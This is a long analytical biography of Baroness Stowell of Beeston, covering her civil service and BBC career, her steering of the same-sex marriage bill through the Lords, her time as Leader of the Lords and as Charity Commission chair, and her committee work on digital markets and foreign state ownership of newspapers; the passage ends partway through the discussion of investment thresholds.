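# Tina Stowell, Baroness Stowell of Beeston: career and public views

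## From the civil service to the Lords front bench, 1986 to 2014

Tina Stowell, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, is a British Conservative politician who has sat in the House of Lords since January 2011. She was Leader of the House of Lords from July 2014 to July 2016, and chaired the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, from February 2018 to February 2021. On 19 January 2022 she became chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, whose February 2024 report on large language models (the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) made her views on AI widely known. Some reference works still list her as chair, but she left the post on 30 January 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career*, the official list of her posts.

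The House of Lords is the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Its members mostly revise bills from the elected House of Commons. Stowell is a life peer, meaning she holds her title for life and cannot pass it on. A whip is a party manager who organises votes, and in the Lords the government's whips also speak for departments. A select committee is a cross-party group of members that takes evidence and publishes recommendations, which the government replies to but need not follow.

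### Beeston, Downing Street and the Conservative leader's office

Stowell grew up in Beeston, just outside Nottingham, where her father was a painter and decorator and her mother worked in a factory. She left school at 16, went to the local further education college and moved to London at 18, according to a profile by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. She planned to become a secretary. She joined the Ministry of Defence in 1986, went to the British Embassy in Washington two years later, and from 1991 spent five years in the press office at 10 Downing Street while John Major was prime minister. She left the civil service in 1996, aged 28, and received an MBE, a junior British honour, in that summer's list.

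Stowell then spent a couple of years in the private sector, including a spell as personal assistant to the television interviewer David Frost, before moving into party politics. *The Rt Hon Baroness Stowell of Beeston MBE*, the biography on her own website, says she ran William Hague's office when he led the Conservatives in opposition. HuffPost's *Baroness Stowell* gives her formal title as the slightly more junior deputy chief of staff, from 1998 to 2001. Her website also advertises her as a paid speaker, which is a reason for caution about its account of her achievements.

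### The BBC and the Bromsgrove dispute

In November 2001 Stowell joined the BBC as deputy secretary, and in 2003 she became head of communications for its governing body. This was the Board of Governors until the BBC Trust replaced it in 2007, though biographies tend to call it the Trust even in 2003. She worked for both bodies, under three chairmen: Gavyn Davies, Michael Grade and Michael Lyons. In September 2008 she moved to the BBC's management as head of corporate affairs.

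She still held that job in February 2010, when she sought the Conservative nomination for Bromsgrove, a safe seat in Worcestershire. Labour MPs called on her to resign from the BBC, arguing that she had a conflict of interest. The objection was reasonable, because the BBC has a duty to be impartial between the parties, she was one of the people in charge of its public image, and a general election was only months away. But the BBC had hired her after she spent three years with Hague, so it almost certainly knew her politics. The nomination went to Sajid Javid, later a Conservative chancellor, so the question of how a BBC executive could also be a parliamentary candidate never had to be settled. Stowell remained head of corporate affairs until September 2010.

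Four months later, on 10 January 2011, she became a life peer. That September she was made a government whip, with the title Baroness in Waiting. From September 2012 she also spoke in the Lords for the Department for Work and Pensions and on women and equalities, a brief that included the bill for which she became known.

### What the marriage bill did

The Civil Partnership Act of 2004 let same-sex couples register a partnership with legal rights equivalent to those of marriage, but they still could not marry. The Marriage (Same Sex Couples) Bill let them marry in England and Wales, in register offices and approved premises such as hotels. It also allowed people to change their legal gender without first ending their marriage.

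Religious weddings were a harder issue, which the government addressed with a "quadruple lock". Stowell set it out when she opened the Lords debate on 3 June 2013, according to the Hansard text in Parallel Parliament's *Marriage (Same Sex Couples) Bill* (2013). The bill stated that nobody could compel a religious organisation or minister to marry a same-sex couple. Organisations that wanted to hold such weddings had to opt in, as the Quakers, the Unitarians and liberal Jews had said they would. An amendment to the Equality Act meant that a refusal would not count as unlawful discrimination. The legal duty of Church of England and Church in Wales clergy to marry their parishioners would not extend to same-sex couples.

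### The opponents

The Conservatives were split over the bill. The Courier reported that two Conservative cabinet ministers and ten junior ministers voted against it when the Commons passed it in May. In the Lords, the opposition was led by Lord Dear, a former chief constable and a crossbencher, a peer who belongs to no party. He moved that the House decline to give the bill a second reading, the stage at which a chamber debates a bill's principle. The motion would have stopped the bill if it had passed.

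Dear argued that civil partnerships had already given gay couples equality before the law, so a tiny minority was now asking an affronted majority to give up its understanding of the word "marriage". He warned that teachers who would not endorse same-sex marriage might lose their jobs, and said that marriage rates in Spain had plummeted after a similar change. He also objected that no royal commission or select committee report had preceded the bill, and that no party had mentioned it in its manifesto.

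The argument about the majority weakened within six weeks. By 15 July Dear himself was telling the House that polls put public support for the bill at about 57%. On Spain, he accepted that others might explain the decline differently. The complaint about the manifesto was much stronger. Stowell answered that the Conservatives had promised to consider the case for same-sex marriage in *A Contract for Equalities*, published alongside their 2010 manifesto. A promise to consider something, made outside the manifesto itself, is a weak mandate. Her better points were that the government's public consultation had received nearly 230,000 responses and that MPs had backed the bill by two to one.

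The churches objected to the redefinition of marriage itself. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales' *Comment on the Marriage (Same Sex Couples) Bill’s second reading* quotes a spokesman who restated a "principled objection" and said the aim now was to amend the bill. Justin Welby, the Archbishop of Canterbury, thanked the government for listening carefully, in a speech that Church in Parliament's *Marriage (Same Sex Couples) Bill* (2013) reproduces. Welby and eight other bishops then voted to stop the bill, while five abstained, according to Church Times' *Bishops gather in Lords to vote against gay-marriage Bill* (2013).

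### How Stowell handled the doubters

Stowell, who was a whip, was taking the bill through the Lords but could not use party discipline to pass it. She confirmed to the Marquess of Lothian, a Conservative, that Conservative peers would have a free vote, including those on the front bench.

She conceded as much as possible to people who disagreed. She called the belief that marriage is only for a man and a woman "perfectly legitimate". She told the undecided that everyone has a right to "move at different paces when faced with change" and that no existing marriage would be affected. She also made jokes, mostly about being single and waiting for George Clooney.

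Her closing speech on 4 June, which LGBT Conservatives published in full, was drier and addressed objections in more detail. Some peers feared that the European Court of Human Rights would one day force churches to hold same-sex weddings. Stowell answered that the court would first have to abandon its precedent that states need not provide same-sex marriage, then rank one couple's wishes above the beliefs of an entire faith, and then set aside the guarantee of religious freedom in its own convention. On schools, she said teachers would have to explain the law as a fact but could state their own view of it. When she explained that only the natural-born child of a husband and wife could succeed to the throne, Lord Tebbit asked whether that was discriminatory, and she replied, "It is discriminatory now and we are not changing anything."

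On registrars she gave no ground. They were public servants, she said, and public servants could not exempt themselves from serving same-sex couples.

She then urged undecided peers to vote against Lord Dear's amendment, arguing that only a second reading would let them examine the bill in detail. This gave doubters a way to vote with the government without endorsing same-sex marriage, so not everyone who did so necessarily supported it.

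### The votes

Dear lost by 390 to 148. The division list in UK Parliament's *Marriage (Same Sex Couples) Bill* (2013) shows that Labour peers sided with the government by 160 to 16, Liberal Democrats by 73 to 2 and crossbenchers by 68 to 46. Conservatives split 80 to 66. Without the Conservative votes, Dear would still have lost by 310 to 82. The website credits Stowell with "convincing a huge majority of peers", but most of that majority sat on benches that were already solidly in favour. Her own side was where persuasion could make a difference, and she won narrowly there on a question that had divided the party's ministers.

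Five more votes followed at report stage, when the House considers detailed amendments, and all five amendments failed. Lord Mackay of Clashfern wanted the law to use separate names for same-sex and opposite-sex marriage. Baroness Cumberlege wanted a conscience exemption for existing registrars, and Dear wanted a clause protecting teachers. Lord Elton proposed rules for the ceremony at which a civil partnership becomes a marriage, and Baroness Deech proposed a wider review of civil partnerships that would cover carers and family members who live together. Stowell told the House on 15 July that more Conservative peers had voted with the bill than against it in five of the six divisions, and that they had split evenly on the registrars amendment.

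Lord Framlingham, a Conservative opponent of the bill, said that day that the House had acted as "a bulldozer" and had not accepted one meaningful amendment. Stowell replied that the government had made 23 substantial amendments, 17 of them in the Lords. Both speeches are in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 15th July 2013* (2013). The two claims are less contradictory than they sound, because the critics lost every vote they forced, but the government then wrote some of their concerns into its own amendments. One amended the Public Order Act to protect free speech. Under another, nobody could compel a person "by any means" to conduct a same-sex wedding. The Commons had voted 321 to 163 against an attempt to strengthen that protection. Lord Brennan, a Labour peer who had voted with Dear in June, praised the new wording.

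Stowell used the same method with the bill's supporters on pensions. Occupational schemes could ignore contributions from before 2005 when working out what they owed a dead member's same-sex spouse. Lord Alli, a Labour peer and gay rights campaigner, wanted to end this difference in treatment. Stowell would not impose a cost that nobody had yet measured, but Alli accepted her offer of a review that would report by July 2014 and a power for ministers to change the law afterwards without a new act.

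The bill then passed its third reading without a vote (PinkNews, *Equal marriage bill passes Third Reading in House of Lords*, 2013) and became law on 17 July.

### Were the Lords majorities "much larger"?

According to Stowell's website, peers backed the change "by margins much larger than in the Commons". The Commons figures come from UK Parliament's *MPs debate Marriage (Same Sex Couples) Bill* (2013) and *Commons remaining stages* (2013). UK Parliament's *Marriage (Same Sex Couples) Bill* (2013) summarises each stage in the Lords.

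| Vote in 2013 | Government side | Other side | Majority | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons, second reading, 5 February | 400 | 175 | 225 | 69.6% |
| Commons, third reading, 21 May | 366 | 161 | 205 | 69.4% |
| Lords, Dear's amendment, 4 June | 390 | 148 | 242 | 72.5% |
| Lords, separate names, 8 July | 314 | 119 | 195 | 72.5% |
| Lords, registrars, 8 July | 278 | 103 | 175 | 73.0% |
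| Lords, teachers, 8 July | 163 | 32 | 131 | 83.6% |
| Lords, conversion ceremonies, 8 July | 84 | 15 | 69 | 84.8% |
| Lords, civil partnership review, 10 July | 267 | 89 | 178 | 75.0% |

At second reading, the closest comparison, the Lords majority was 17 votes larger than the Commons majority, and the government's share of the vote was about three percentage points higher. The claim is therefore right that the Lords majority was larger, but it overstates the difference. The lopsided votes on teachers and conversion ceremonies don't justify the overstatement, because few peers voted, the questions were points of detail, and the majorities were smaller than in either Commons vote.

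Even the 17 votes may overstate the Lords' support for the bill. MPs had voted on whether it should go forward, while peers voted on whether to refuse it further consideration. Framlingham referred to colleagues who had supported second reading "for constitutional reasons", and Stowell had invited undecided peers to do much the same. Nobody can say how many of the 390 did so, because the Lords never held a straight vote on the finished bill.

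The larger margins surprised people at the time. Dear said his side had been "more than a little surprised" by the level of support. *The Spectator*, a right-leaning magazine, named Stowell its Peer of the Year for 2013, and PinkNews and the gay rights charity Stonewall each named her politician of the year.

On 7 October 2013 she left the whips' office to become parliamentary under-secretary at Communities and Local Government, her first post as a departmental minister. She held it for nine months, until she became Leader of the House of Lords in the July 2014 reshuffle.

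## Leader of the Lords and chair of the Charity Commission, 2014 to 2021

The Leader of the House of Lords runs the government's business in the chamber and also speaks for the House as a whole. Stowell took over on 15 July 2014 from Lord Hill, who had been a full member of the Cabinet. She would only "attend" Cabinet, and her salary would be £78,891, compared with Hill's £101,038, according to the BBC's *Lords leader Baroness Stowell rejects Tory 'top-up' salary*.

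### The row over Cabinet rank

The Ministerial and Other Salaries Act 1975 allows 21 Cabinet salaries, plus one for the Lord Chancellor. David Cameron, the prime minister, had used them all, partly because William Hague kept full Cabinet rank when he moved from foreign secretary to Leader of the Commons. Hague's last two predecessors in that job had only attended Cabinet. Cameron wrongly told Conservative peers that the act had made it "not possible" to include Stowell. *The House of Lords leadership row highlights the weaknesses* (Russell and Hazell, 2014) explained that the act limits how many Cabinet members can draw a salary, and that Cameron could have given one of the 21 to Stowell.

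Peers had a practical reason to care about the Leader's rank, because the Leader has to tell ministers when a bill will not get through the Lords, and sometimes has to block it. The Lords Constitution Committee reported on the matter within ten days and warned that the Cabinet might not fully listen to the House's views if the Leader was not a full member. It found no previous Leader without Cabinet rank. Until 2005 the Lord Chancellor had always been a peer too, so the Lords had gone from two guaranteed Cabinet seats to none in nine years.

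The Conservative Lord Forsyth made the first protest the day after the appointment. Stowell told him, "I do not need status in order to get things done," according to Parallel Parliament's *Leader of the House* (2014). She also suggested that Lord Carrington might once have led the Lords without full Cabinet membership, which does not fit the committee's finding. Stowell never really answered the objection from Lord Cormack, another Conservative, that the issue was the status of the House, not hers.

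On the day of the appointment, the Conservative Party had offered to make up the £22,000 difference in pay. This made things worse, because the Leader serves every party in the House, and peers objected to one party paying part of her wages. Stowell turned the money down a week later, telling Cameron that her salary should come from "a single source", public funds. She was right to refuse, but doing so left her earning over a fifth less than her male predecessor.

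On 28 July Baroness Boothroyd, a crossbencher and former Speaker of the Commons, moved a motion that welcomed Stowell's appointment, regretted her exclusion from the full Cabinet and asked Cameron to reconsider. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 28th July 2014* (2014) reproduces the debate, in which peers suggested several remedies. Lord MacGregor wanted to amend the 1975 act, and two former Cabinet secretaries suggested that another minister could give up a seat or a salary.

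Stowell replied that she had taken the marriage bill through the Lords while she was only a whip, so results depended on the quality of her arguments. She invited peers to think of her as "the Beyoncé of your Lordships' House". On pay, she described a photograph in her office of a group of Nottingham women, including her mother, who would have preferred her to earn what Hill had earned but would be proud that she had taken the job. When Lord Richard asked whether she would have a vote in Cabinet, she admitted that she would not, but said the Cabinet had not held a formal vote for many years.

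It was a good speech, but the marriage bill was a poor comparison. That bill was government policy, and Stowell's task had been to persuade the Lords to pass it. Boothroyd was worried about the opposite task, telling the Cabinet that the Lords would not accept something.

Boothroyd won the vote by 177 to 29. UK Parliament's *Leader of the House of Lords* (2014) lists 21 Conservatives for the motion and 22 against, and most of the 22 held government jobs. The vote did not bind Cameron, who had promised to fix the problem if he won the general election. In May 2015 he made Stowell a full member of the Cabinet. She later told MPs that she had proved she could represent the Lords without that rank, but outsiders can't check this because Cabinet discussions are private.

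### What the tax credit regulations did

The 2015 election gave the Conservatives a majority in the Commons and ended their coalition with the Liberal Democrats, whose peers moved into opposition. Conservative ministers could now easily lose votes in the Lords. Russell (2015), in *The Lords, Politics and Finance*, thought this change mattered more than any single vote, because Labour governments had faced regular Lords defeats for years and Conservative ones had not.

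The most serious defeats came on 26 October 2015. Tax credits were state payments that topped up the incomes of low-paid workers and families with children. The government wanted to cut them through a statutory instrument, regulations that ministers make under an existing act. Peers can approve or reject such an instrument but cannot amend it.

Stowell set out three changes to tax credits, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tax Credits (Income Thresholds and Determination of Rates) (Amendment) Regulations 2015* (2015). The income at which working tax credit began to shrink would fall from £6,420 a year to £3,850. Above that point, claimants would lose 48p of each extra pound instead of 41p. The government would recalculate an award if the claimant's income rose by more than £2,500 during the year, instead of £5,000.

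The first two changes compounded each other. For someone earning £10,000, the old rules reduced the maximum award by £1,468 and the new ones would have reduced it by £2,952, a loss of nearly £1,500 a year. Baroness Manzoor, a Liberal Democrat, cited an estimate by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research body, that three million working families would lose an average of about £1,000 a year. Stowell answered that a higher minimum wage, income tax cuts and more free childcare were part of the same package. But Baroness Meacher, a crossbencher, said the institute had taken the wider tax and benefit changes into account and still found that the poorest working families would lose most.

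### The votes of 26 October

Peers considered four amendments. Manzoor's was "fatal", meaning it would have rejected the regulations outright. Meacher and the Labour peer Baroness Hollis wanted the House to refuse to consider the regulations until the government had met certain conditions. The Bishop of Portsmouth's would have let the regulations through while recording the House's concerns. The results are in UK Parliament's *Tax Credits (Income Thresholds and Determination of Rates) (Amendment) Regulations 2015* (2015) and its companion records for Meacher's and Hollis's amendments.

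| Amendment | Effect | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manzoor | Reject the regulations | 99 | 310 |
| Meacher | Wait for a government response to the Institute for Fiscal Studies | 307 | 277 |
| Hollis | Wait for a scheme protecting existing low-income claimants for at least three years | 289 | 272 |
| Bishop of Portsmouth | Approve the regulations, but ask ministers to consult and think again | No vote | No vote |

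Church in Parliament's *Divisions* (2015) explains that the bishop's amendment fell because the House had already passed the two before it. Some bishops had abstained on the other three amendments because the bishop's was the only one they wanted to support.

### Did the Lords break a convention?

Stowell argued mainly that the Commons had held the final word on finance for over 300 years, and that these regulations would save £4.4 billion in the next year alone. By her count, the Lords had defeated secondary legislation only five times since the Second World War, and never on a financial matter. She also said MPs had backed the cuts in three votes, though the government later counted two. The Commons can reverse Lords changes to a bill, but it cannot overrule the Lords on a statutory instrument. Lord Mackay of Clashfern, a former Conservative Lord Chancellor, agreed that the motions did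 not treat the elected House's decision on a financial matter as final.

Her opponents had several good answers. Lord Tyler, a Liberal Democrat, quoted a 2006 joint committee of both Houses, which had said that the Lords should not regularly reject statutory instruments but could do so in exceptional circumstances. Stowell replied that the same committee had told opposition parties not to defeat an instrument "simply because they disagree with it". Wheeler (2015), in *When Should the Lords Reject Secondary Legislation?*, doubted that the Commons' financial privilege covered regulations, because it had developed around bills. In 1994 the Lords had reaffirmed its "unfettered freedom" to vote on regulations. The Tax Credits Act 2002 also gave the Lords a veto over regulations like these, a point that Taylor (2015), in *The House of Lords and Constitutional Conventions*, attributed to Russell.

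The choice of procedure hurt the government's case most. It could have put the cuts in a finance bill, where peers would have had almost no power over them. Stowell pointed out that Labour's 2002 act allowed changes by regulation, but the act also required both Houses to approve the regulations. The government chose that route, so it could not reasonably treat the Lords' approval as a formality.

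The Clerk of the Parliaments, the Lords' senior official, had advised Meacher that her amendment was not fatal, because the government would not need to start again with a new instrument. Stowell rejected the distinction between fatal and non-fatal amendments, because both Meacher's and Hollis's would withhold the House's approval. She overstated the effect of Meacher's, since ministers could have met its condition by writing a report. Hollis's was closer to a rejection because it required full protection for existing claimants. That would have used up much of the money the cuts were meant to save, so the government could have met the condition only by changing its policy.

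On balance, the Lords did something new but did not break a clear rule. Meacher admitted that none of her precedents involved the budget, and nobody could show that the convention Stowell relied on applied to regulations. Even the government later agreed that the votes had exposed "a lack of clarity" about what the convention was.

### Stowell's part, and the Strathclyde Review

Stowell moved the regulations herself, although they were Treasury business and the Treasury had a minister in the Lords, Lord O'Neill. Manzoor complained about this with some justification, because having the Leader at the dispatch box made the debate largely about the powers of the House, when peers also wanted answers about family incomes. Stowell told peers that she had seen the chancellor, George Osborne, that morning, and that he would "listen very carefully" if they expressed their concern through the bishop's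 amendment. But she could not promise any change to the cuts, so peers who wanted one had little reason to accept this offer.

The government lost twice that evening. LSE's *The House of Lords powers on statutory instruments survive* notes that the government then dropped the cuts and that Osborne used the decision for political advantage.

The day after the votes, Cameron asked Lord Strathclyde, a former Conservative Leader of the Lords, to review how to protect the Commons' primacy. He was an odd choice. In 1999 Strathclyde had himself declared the convention against opposing secondary legislation "dead". His report that December offered three options, which the UK Government's *Government Response to the Strathclyde Review* (2016) sets out:

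1. Remove the Lords from the process altogether.
2. Have the Lords pass a resolution defining when it could use its veto.
3. Legislate so that the Commons could override a Lords vote against an instrument.

Strathclyde recommended the third option, which would have turned the Lords' veto into a power to ask MPs to think again. Four select committees examined the report, and Public Law for Everyone's *The House of Lords and secondary legislation* (2016) describes several of their reports as highly critical. By the time the government decided, Theresa May had replaced Cameron and Stowell had left office. Her successor, Baroness Evans, made a statement to the House on 17 November 2016. In its full response in December, the government accepted Strathclyde's reasoning but left the Lords' veto in place, warning that it might legislate if peers again blocked a measure as they had blocked the cuts.

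Stowell's own summary of this period is more flattering. She told MPs in 2018 that people had predicted the government would fail to get its full legislative programme through the Lords, and that she had proved them wrong. That may be fair to say of the government's bills, but it leaves out the tax credit cuts, which were regulations and mattered more than most bills. She also cited quieter work, such as persuading Cameron and his deputy, Nick Clegg, to support a private member's bill that let the Lords expel members.

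### MPs reject her for the Charity Commission

Stowell left the government on 14 July 2016. In January 2018 Matt Hancock, the culture secretary, named her as his choice to chair the Charity Commission. A panel had interviewed six of the 38 applicants and found three suitable, and ministers chose from those three.

The Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee questioned Stowell on 20 February 2018 (*Pre-appointment hearing for Chair of Charity Commission*, 2018). She had been a trustee of two charities, Crimestoppers since July 2017 and the Transformation Trust for a few weeks, and had attended about three board meetings between them. Neither post had been advertised. Lord Ashcroft, a former Conservative treasurer, had invited her to join Crimestoppers, which he founded. MPs asked whether she had taken the roles to prepare for this application, and she said that Crimestoppers had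 approached her before the Commission job was advertised.

Stowell did not claim to know charities well. She argued that public trust in them had fallen, as it had in politics and business, because large organisations seemed to serve the people in charge. She said that an outsider could see this better, and that her years in BBC governance had taught her how to support an organisation while holding it to account. When she called herself "a veteran outsider", several MPs pointed out that she had worked for a party leader, run corporate affairs at the BBC and sat in the Cabinet, and she had to concede that she had become an insider.

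Her independence was also a concern. Jo Stevens, a Labour MP, listed her votes for welfare cuts that charities had opposed and for the 2014 Lobbying Act, which many charities said restricted their campaigning. Stowell answered that ministers have to vote with the government, and that she would leave the Conservative Party if she got the job. She insisted that leaving was her own decision.

The committee unanimously refused to support her and told Hancock so that afternoon. Its four grounds were her lack of experience, doubts about her neutrality, concerns about the recruitment process and her performance at the hearing. Its full report called her answers vague, according to May (2018), in *MPs publish report into Charity Commission Chair appointment*. The report also repeated an allegation from charities that the panel had preferred another, politically neutral candidate, but the committee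 said it could not establish whether this was true.

The committee had no power to block the appointment. Hancock insisted that Stowell had his "full backing" (Kentish, *Government pick for Charity Commission lacks 'experience, insight, knowledge and vision'*, 2018) and went ahead. Her three-year term began on 26 February, two days before the committee published its report. The government formally replied that the panel had not ranked the candidates but had agreed unanimously that Stowell was exceptionally strong. It also said, correctly, that the job description had not asked for experience of the charity sector (Civil Society, *Government formally responds to the DCMS Committee on Stowell appointment*, 2018). But the description did ask for an understanding of the sector, and the MPs had seen little sign of it.

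Stowell kept her promise. From 22 February 2018 she sat as a non-affiliated peer, meaning one who belongs to no party group.

### Public expectations and Oxfam

Stowell's main idea as chair was that charities owe the public more than compliance with the law. She had told the MPs that people expect better behaviour from a charity than from a company, so they are angrier when a charity fails. She also thought that organisations under criticism explained themselves too readily and took too long to change.

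Stowell had a legal basis for emphasising public expectations, since the Charities Act 2011 makes increasing public trust and confidence in charities the Commission's first objective. But the law requires charities to pursue their stated purposes for the public benefit, not to be popular, and some of those purposes, such as helping prisoners or asylum seekers, will always annoy part of the public. Critics in the sector feared that a regulator who talked constantly about expectations would come to enforce majority opinion.

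Oxfam was the easier case for her argument. In February 2018 *The Times* reported that Oxfam staff had paid for sex in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. The Commission opened its inquiry before Stowell arrived, but she had told the MPs that Oxfam's founding documents committed it to protecting the vulnerable as well as relieving poverty, which made the scandal a failure of its basic purpose. The inquiry's report in June 2019 took a similar line. It found that Oxfam had repeatedly fallen short of the standards expected of it and had tolerated poor behaviour, and the Commission issued an official warning. The Commission also had its own failure to account for, since Oxfam had sent it a report in 2011. Stowell had called it "disappointing" that the Commission was not more curious then.

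### The "culture wars" dispute

In September 2020 the National Trust, which looks after historic houses and countryside, published a report on its properties' links with colonialism and slavery. Some members and Conservative MPs accused it of pursuing a political agenda, particularly because the report included Chartwell, Winston Churchill's home. Stowell said publicly that the Trust should not lose sight of what people expected of it. In November she wrote in the *Mail on Sunday* that charities should stay out of party politics and the culture wars.

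Stowell's warning that charities could lose half their supporters was sensible advice, and her defenders could say that a regulator is entitled to give it because charities depend on donors of every political view. But she gave it while the Commission she led was looking into complaints about the Trust, and heritage charities ordinarily research the history of their own houses. In March 2021, just after her term ended, the Commission found no grounds for regulatory action against the Trust, which her comments had put under pressure.

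### Did she reverse the decline in trust?

Stowell has since claimed that she reversed a decline in public trust in charities. In the Commission's own surveys, people rate their trust from 0 to 10. The average was 6.7 in 2014, 5.7 in 2016 and 5.5 in 2018, the year she became chair. It then rose to 6.2 in 2020 and 6.4 in 2021. The decline therefore reversed while she was chair, with about three-quarters of the fall since 2014 recovered.

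It is much less clear whether she caused this recovery. The 2018 survey came out months after the Oxfam scandal broke, so some recovery was likely as the story faded. The earlier fall had followed the 2015 scandals over aggressive fundraising and the collapse of the charity Kids Company, and a new Fundraising Regulator had been working since 2016 to clean up fundraising. Charities also tightened their safeguarding after Oxfam, partly under pressure from the Commission. By 2021 the pandemic had given many people a reason to think well of charities. The Commission probably helped, but the surveys can't separate its work from everything else, let alone isolate its chair's effect.

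Stowell served one term and left in February 2021. She remained non-affiliated until 11 July, when she returned to the Conservative benches.

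## Chairing the Communications and Digital Committee, and the law on foreign ownership of newspapers

Stowell became chair of the Communications and Digital Committee on 19 January 2022, six months after she rejoined the Conservatives. The committee examines the media, the creative industries and digital technology. Its chair runs the hearings, steers members towards an agreed report, signs letters to ministers and speaks for the committee in public, but has only one vote, like every other member. In July 2023 the 13 members included a bishop and Lord Hall, a former director-general of the BBC, and no party had a majority.

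UK Parliament's *Baroness Stowell of Beeston* records that her term ended on 30 January 2025. A rotation rule makes long-serving members leave Lords committees each January, and five others left this one on the same day, according to *Membership Motions* (2025) in Hansard, the official record of debates. Baroness Keeley, a Labour peer, succeeded her.

### Four inquiries

Apart from AI, the committee's main inquiries under Stowell covered BBC funding, the creative industries, digital exclusion and the future of news.

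In July 2022 the committee reported that the BBC licence fee, a flat charge, fell hardest on poor households, but that neither advertising nor a full subscription service could replace it. Ministers said they would review the options themselves, and announced that review in December 2023. After the 2024 election Labour moved the question into the wider review of the BBC's charter, which expires at the end of 2027.

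The creative industries report of January 2023 accused the government of complacency about a sector it often praised. That June ministers published a plan to add £50 billion to the sector's output and create a million jobs by 2030. The digital exclusion report, published the same month, found that 1.7 million households had no internet at home and that the government had not updated its strategy for getting people online since 2014. Ministers set up a group to coordinate departments but refused to write a new strategy. The Labour government published an action plan in February 2025.

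The last of the four, in November 2024, warned of a "two-tier" news environment, in which enthusiasts would have plenty to read while a growing number of people saw little professional journalism. The committee asked for tax incentives for hiring local reporters and for a review of business rates relief on local newspaper offices. When Stowell opened the Lords debate on the report in April 2025, she complained that the chancellor had let the relief expire without a review and that the promised local media strategy was still vague (Hansard's *The Future of News (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (2025)). She ended the debate "not much better informed" about when the strategy would appear.

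She also criticised the BBC, her former employer. She said its central place in British media was "earned, not ordained", and that it would drift into irrelevance unless it dealt with the reasons some viewers felt caricatured.

### The letter on digital markets

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill let the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, set rules of conduct for the most powerful technology firms. Stowell (2023) told Kemi Badenoch, the business secretary, in a letter of 21 July 2023 that the committee considered the bill sound and thought ministers should resist pressure to weaken it.

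The committee cared most about appeals. Under the bill, a firm could challenge a CMA decision only by judicial review, in which a tribunal asks whether the regulator acted lawfully and rationally. The big technology firms wanted a "full merits" appeal, in which the tribunal would reconsider the decision itself. Amazon argued that the regulator might make mistakes in a new regime and so needed a stronger check. Damien Geradin, a competition law professor, replied that legal challenges typically took five years or more, by which time the complainant was bankrupt or the market had changed. The committee sided with Geradin and also rejected a compromise that would have put a time limit on merits appeals.

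It asked ministers not to change two other measures. One let a firm defend a breach of the rules if the conduct was "indispensable" to a benefit for consumers. The other dealt with "leveraging", or using power in one market to gain an advantage in another. The letter also asked the Treasury to keep the regulator's funding under review, and asked the CMA to use its earlier research and explain its decisions to Parliament.

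The government kept judicial review for most decisions but allowed merits appeals against fines. It also replaced the word "indispensable". Stowell told the Lords that companies might use an appeal against a fine to reopen the CMA's findings about their conduct, according to Hansard's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Debate*. That was a reasonable worry, since it is hard to argue about the size of a fine without arguing about the offence, but the act kept merits appeals for fines.

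Stowell went further than her committee on leveraging. In early 2024 she backed a Labour proposal for a stronger safeguard, although the committee had thought the original wording adequate. She had changed her mind after hearing from smaller firms and reading how Apple had responded to a court ruling on its app store fees. She told peers twice that she was speaking "in a personal capacity".

### The gap in the law

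Her newspaper amendment to the same bill was also her own initiative. In June 2023 Lloyds Bank took control of the Telegraph's parent company to recover debts from the Barclay family. RedBird IMI then repaid the debts in return for an option to own the Telegraph titles and *The Spectator*. Sheikh Mansour, the vice-president of the United Arab Emirates, controls International Media Investments (IMI), which supplied 75% of RedBird IMI's money. The American private equity firm RedBird Capital supplied the rest, according to News Sniffer's *Telegraph sale poised to go ahead after Lords foreign ownership vote*.

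The Enterprise Act 2002 already let the culture secretary intervene in newspaper takeovers, and she did so on 30 November 2023. She asked Ofcom, the communications regulator, whether the deal threatened the accurate presentation of news or the free expression of opinion. Ofcom assessed this by asking whether a buyer had the incentive and ability to influence a paper. The culture secretary would then decide whether to refer the deal to the CMA.

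State ownership was not itself a reason to stop a deal. James Heale of *The Spectator*, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, reported that Stowell wrote to Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, to point this out. She cited the Saudi-linked purchases of stakes in the *Evening Standard* and *The Independent* in 2019 as evidence that the law was weak. Ofcom had found that the buyers might have some ability and incentive to influence the papers, but it saw no editorial effect and advised against a referral. Ministers therefore had some power to act, but the law made them wait for signs of influence, which a patient owner could easily avoid giving.

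### A veto becomes a ban

Stowell's amendment would have allowed a foreign government to buy a newspaper only if the culture secretary and the regulators agreed and both Houses of Parliament then approved the sale. "In other words, it cannot happen unless Parliament says so," she told the Lords in February 2024 (Hansard).

Her three co-signatories were Lord Robertson, a Labour peer and former secretary-general of NATO; Lord Anderson, a crossbench barrister; and Lord Forsyth, the Conservative who had been first to protest about her Cabinet rank in 2014. More than 100 MPs from five parties signed a supporting letter organised by the Conservative Robert Jenrick, according to Lord Ashcroft's *Voters say no to foreign state ownership of UK media* (2024). The Telegraph's journalists were also in revolt.

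The government gave way on 13 March, when peers reached the amendment. Lord Parkinson, the minister, promised legislation to rule out foreign state ownership of newspapers, and Stowell withdrew her amendment. She warned that she might bring it back if the government's text fell short, as the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, noted. The text appeared within two weeks and was stricter than hers. Hansard's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Debate* (2024) has Parkinson's explanation of how it would work:

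1. If the culture secretary has reasonable grounds to believe that a merger would give a foreign state ownership, control or influence, she must notify the CMA.
2. The CMA must investigate.
3. If it finds that the merger would do so, she must block it, or unwind it if it has already happened.

This removed the minister's discretion, which Stowell had identified as the main weakness. The definition of a foreign power also covered senior members of a foreign government acting privately. According to The Spectator Australia, RedBird had insisted that Sheikh Mansour was acting privately.

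Stowell credited Julia Lopez, the media minister, with persuading the government to change its position. That was generous, since ministers gave way only when they faced a likely defeat. The bill became law in May 2024. RedBird IMI had already agreed to sell, and the hedge fund manager Paul Marshall bought *The Spectator* that September for £100 million.

### From 5% to 15%

A total ban would have applied to sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds, which invest worldwide and already held small stakes in British news companies. Parkinson therefore promised an exemption for passive holdings below 5%. Stowell welcomed that figure, saying that such funds usually took only 1 or 2% of a company and that 5% was well below the level at which the CMA would expect an investor to have influence.

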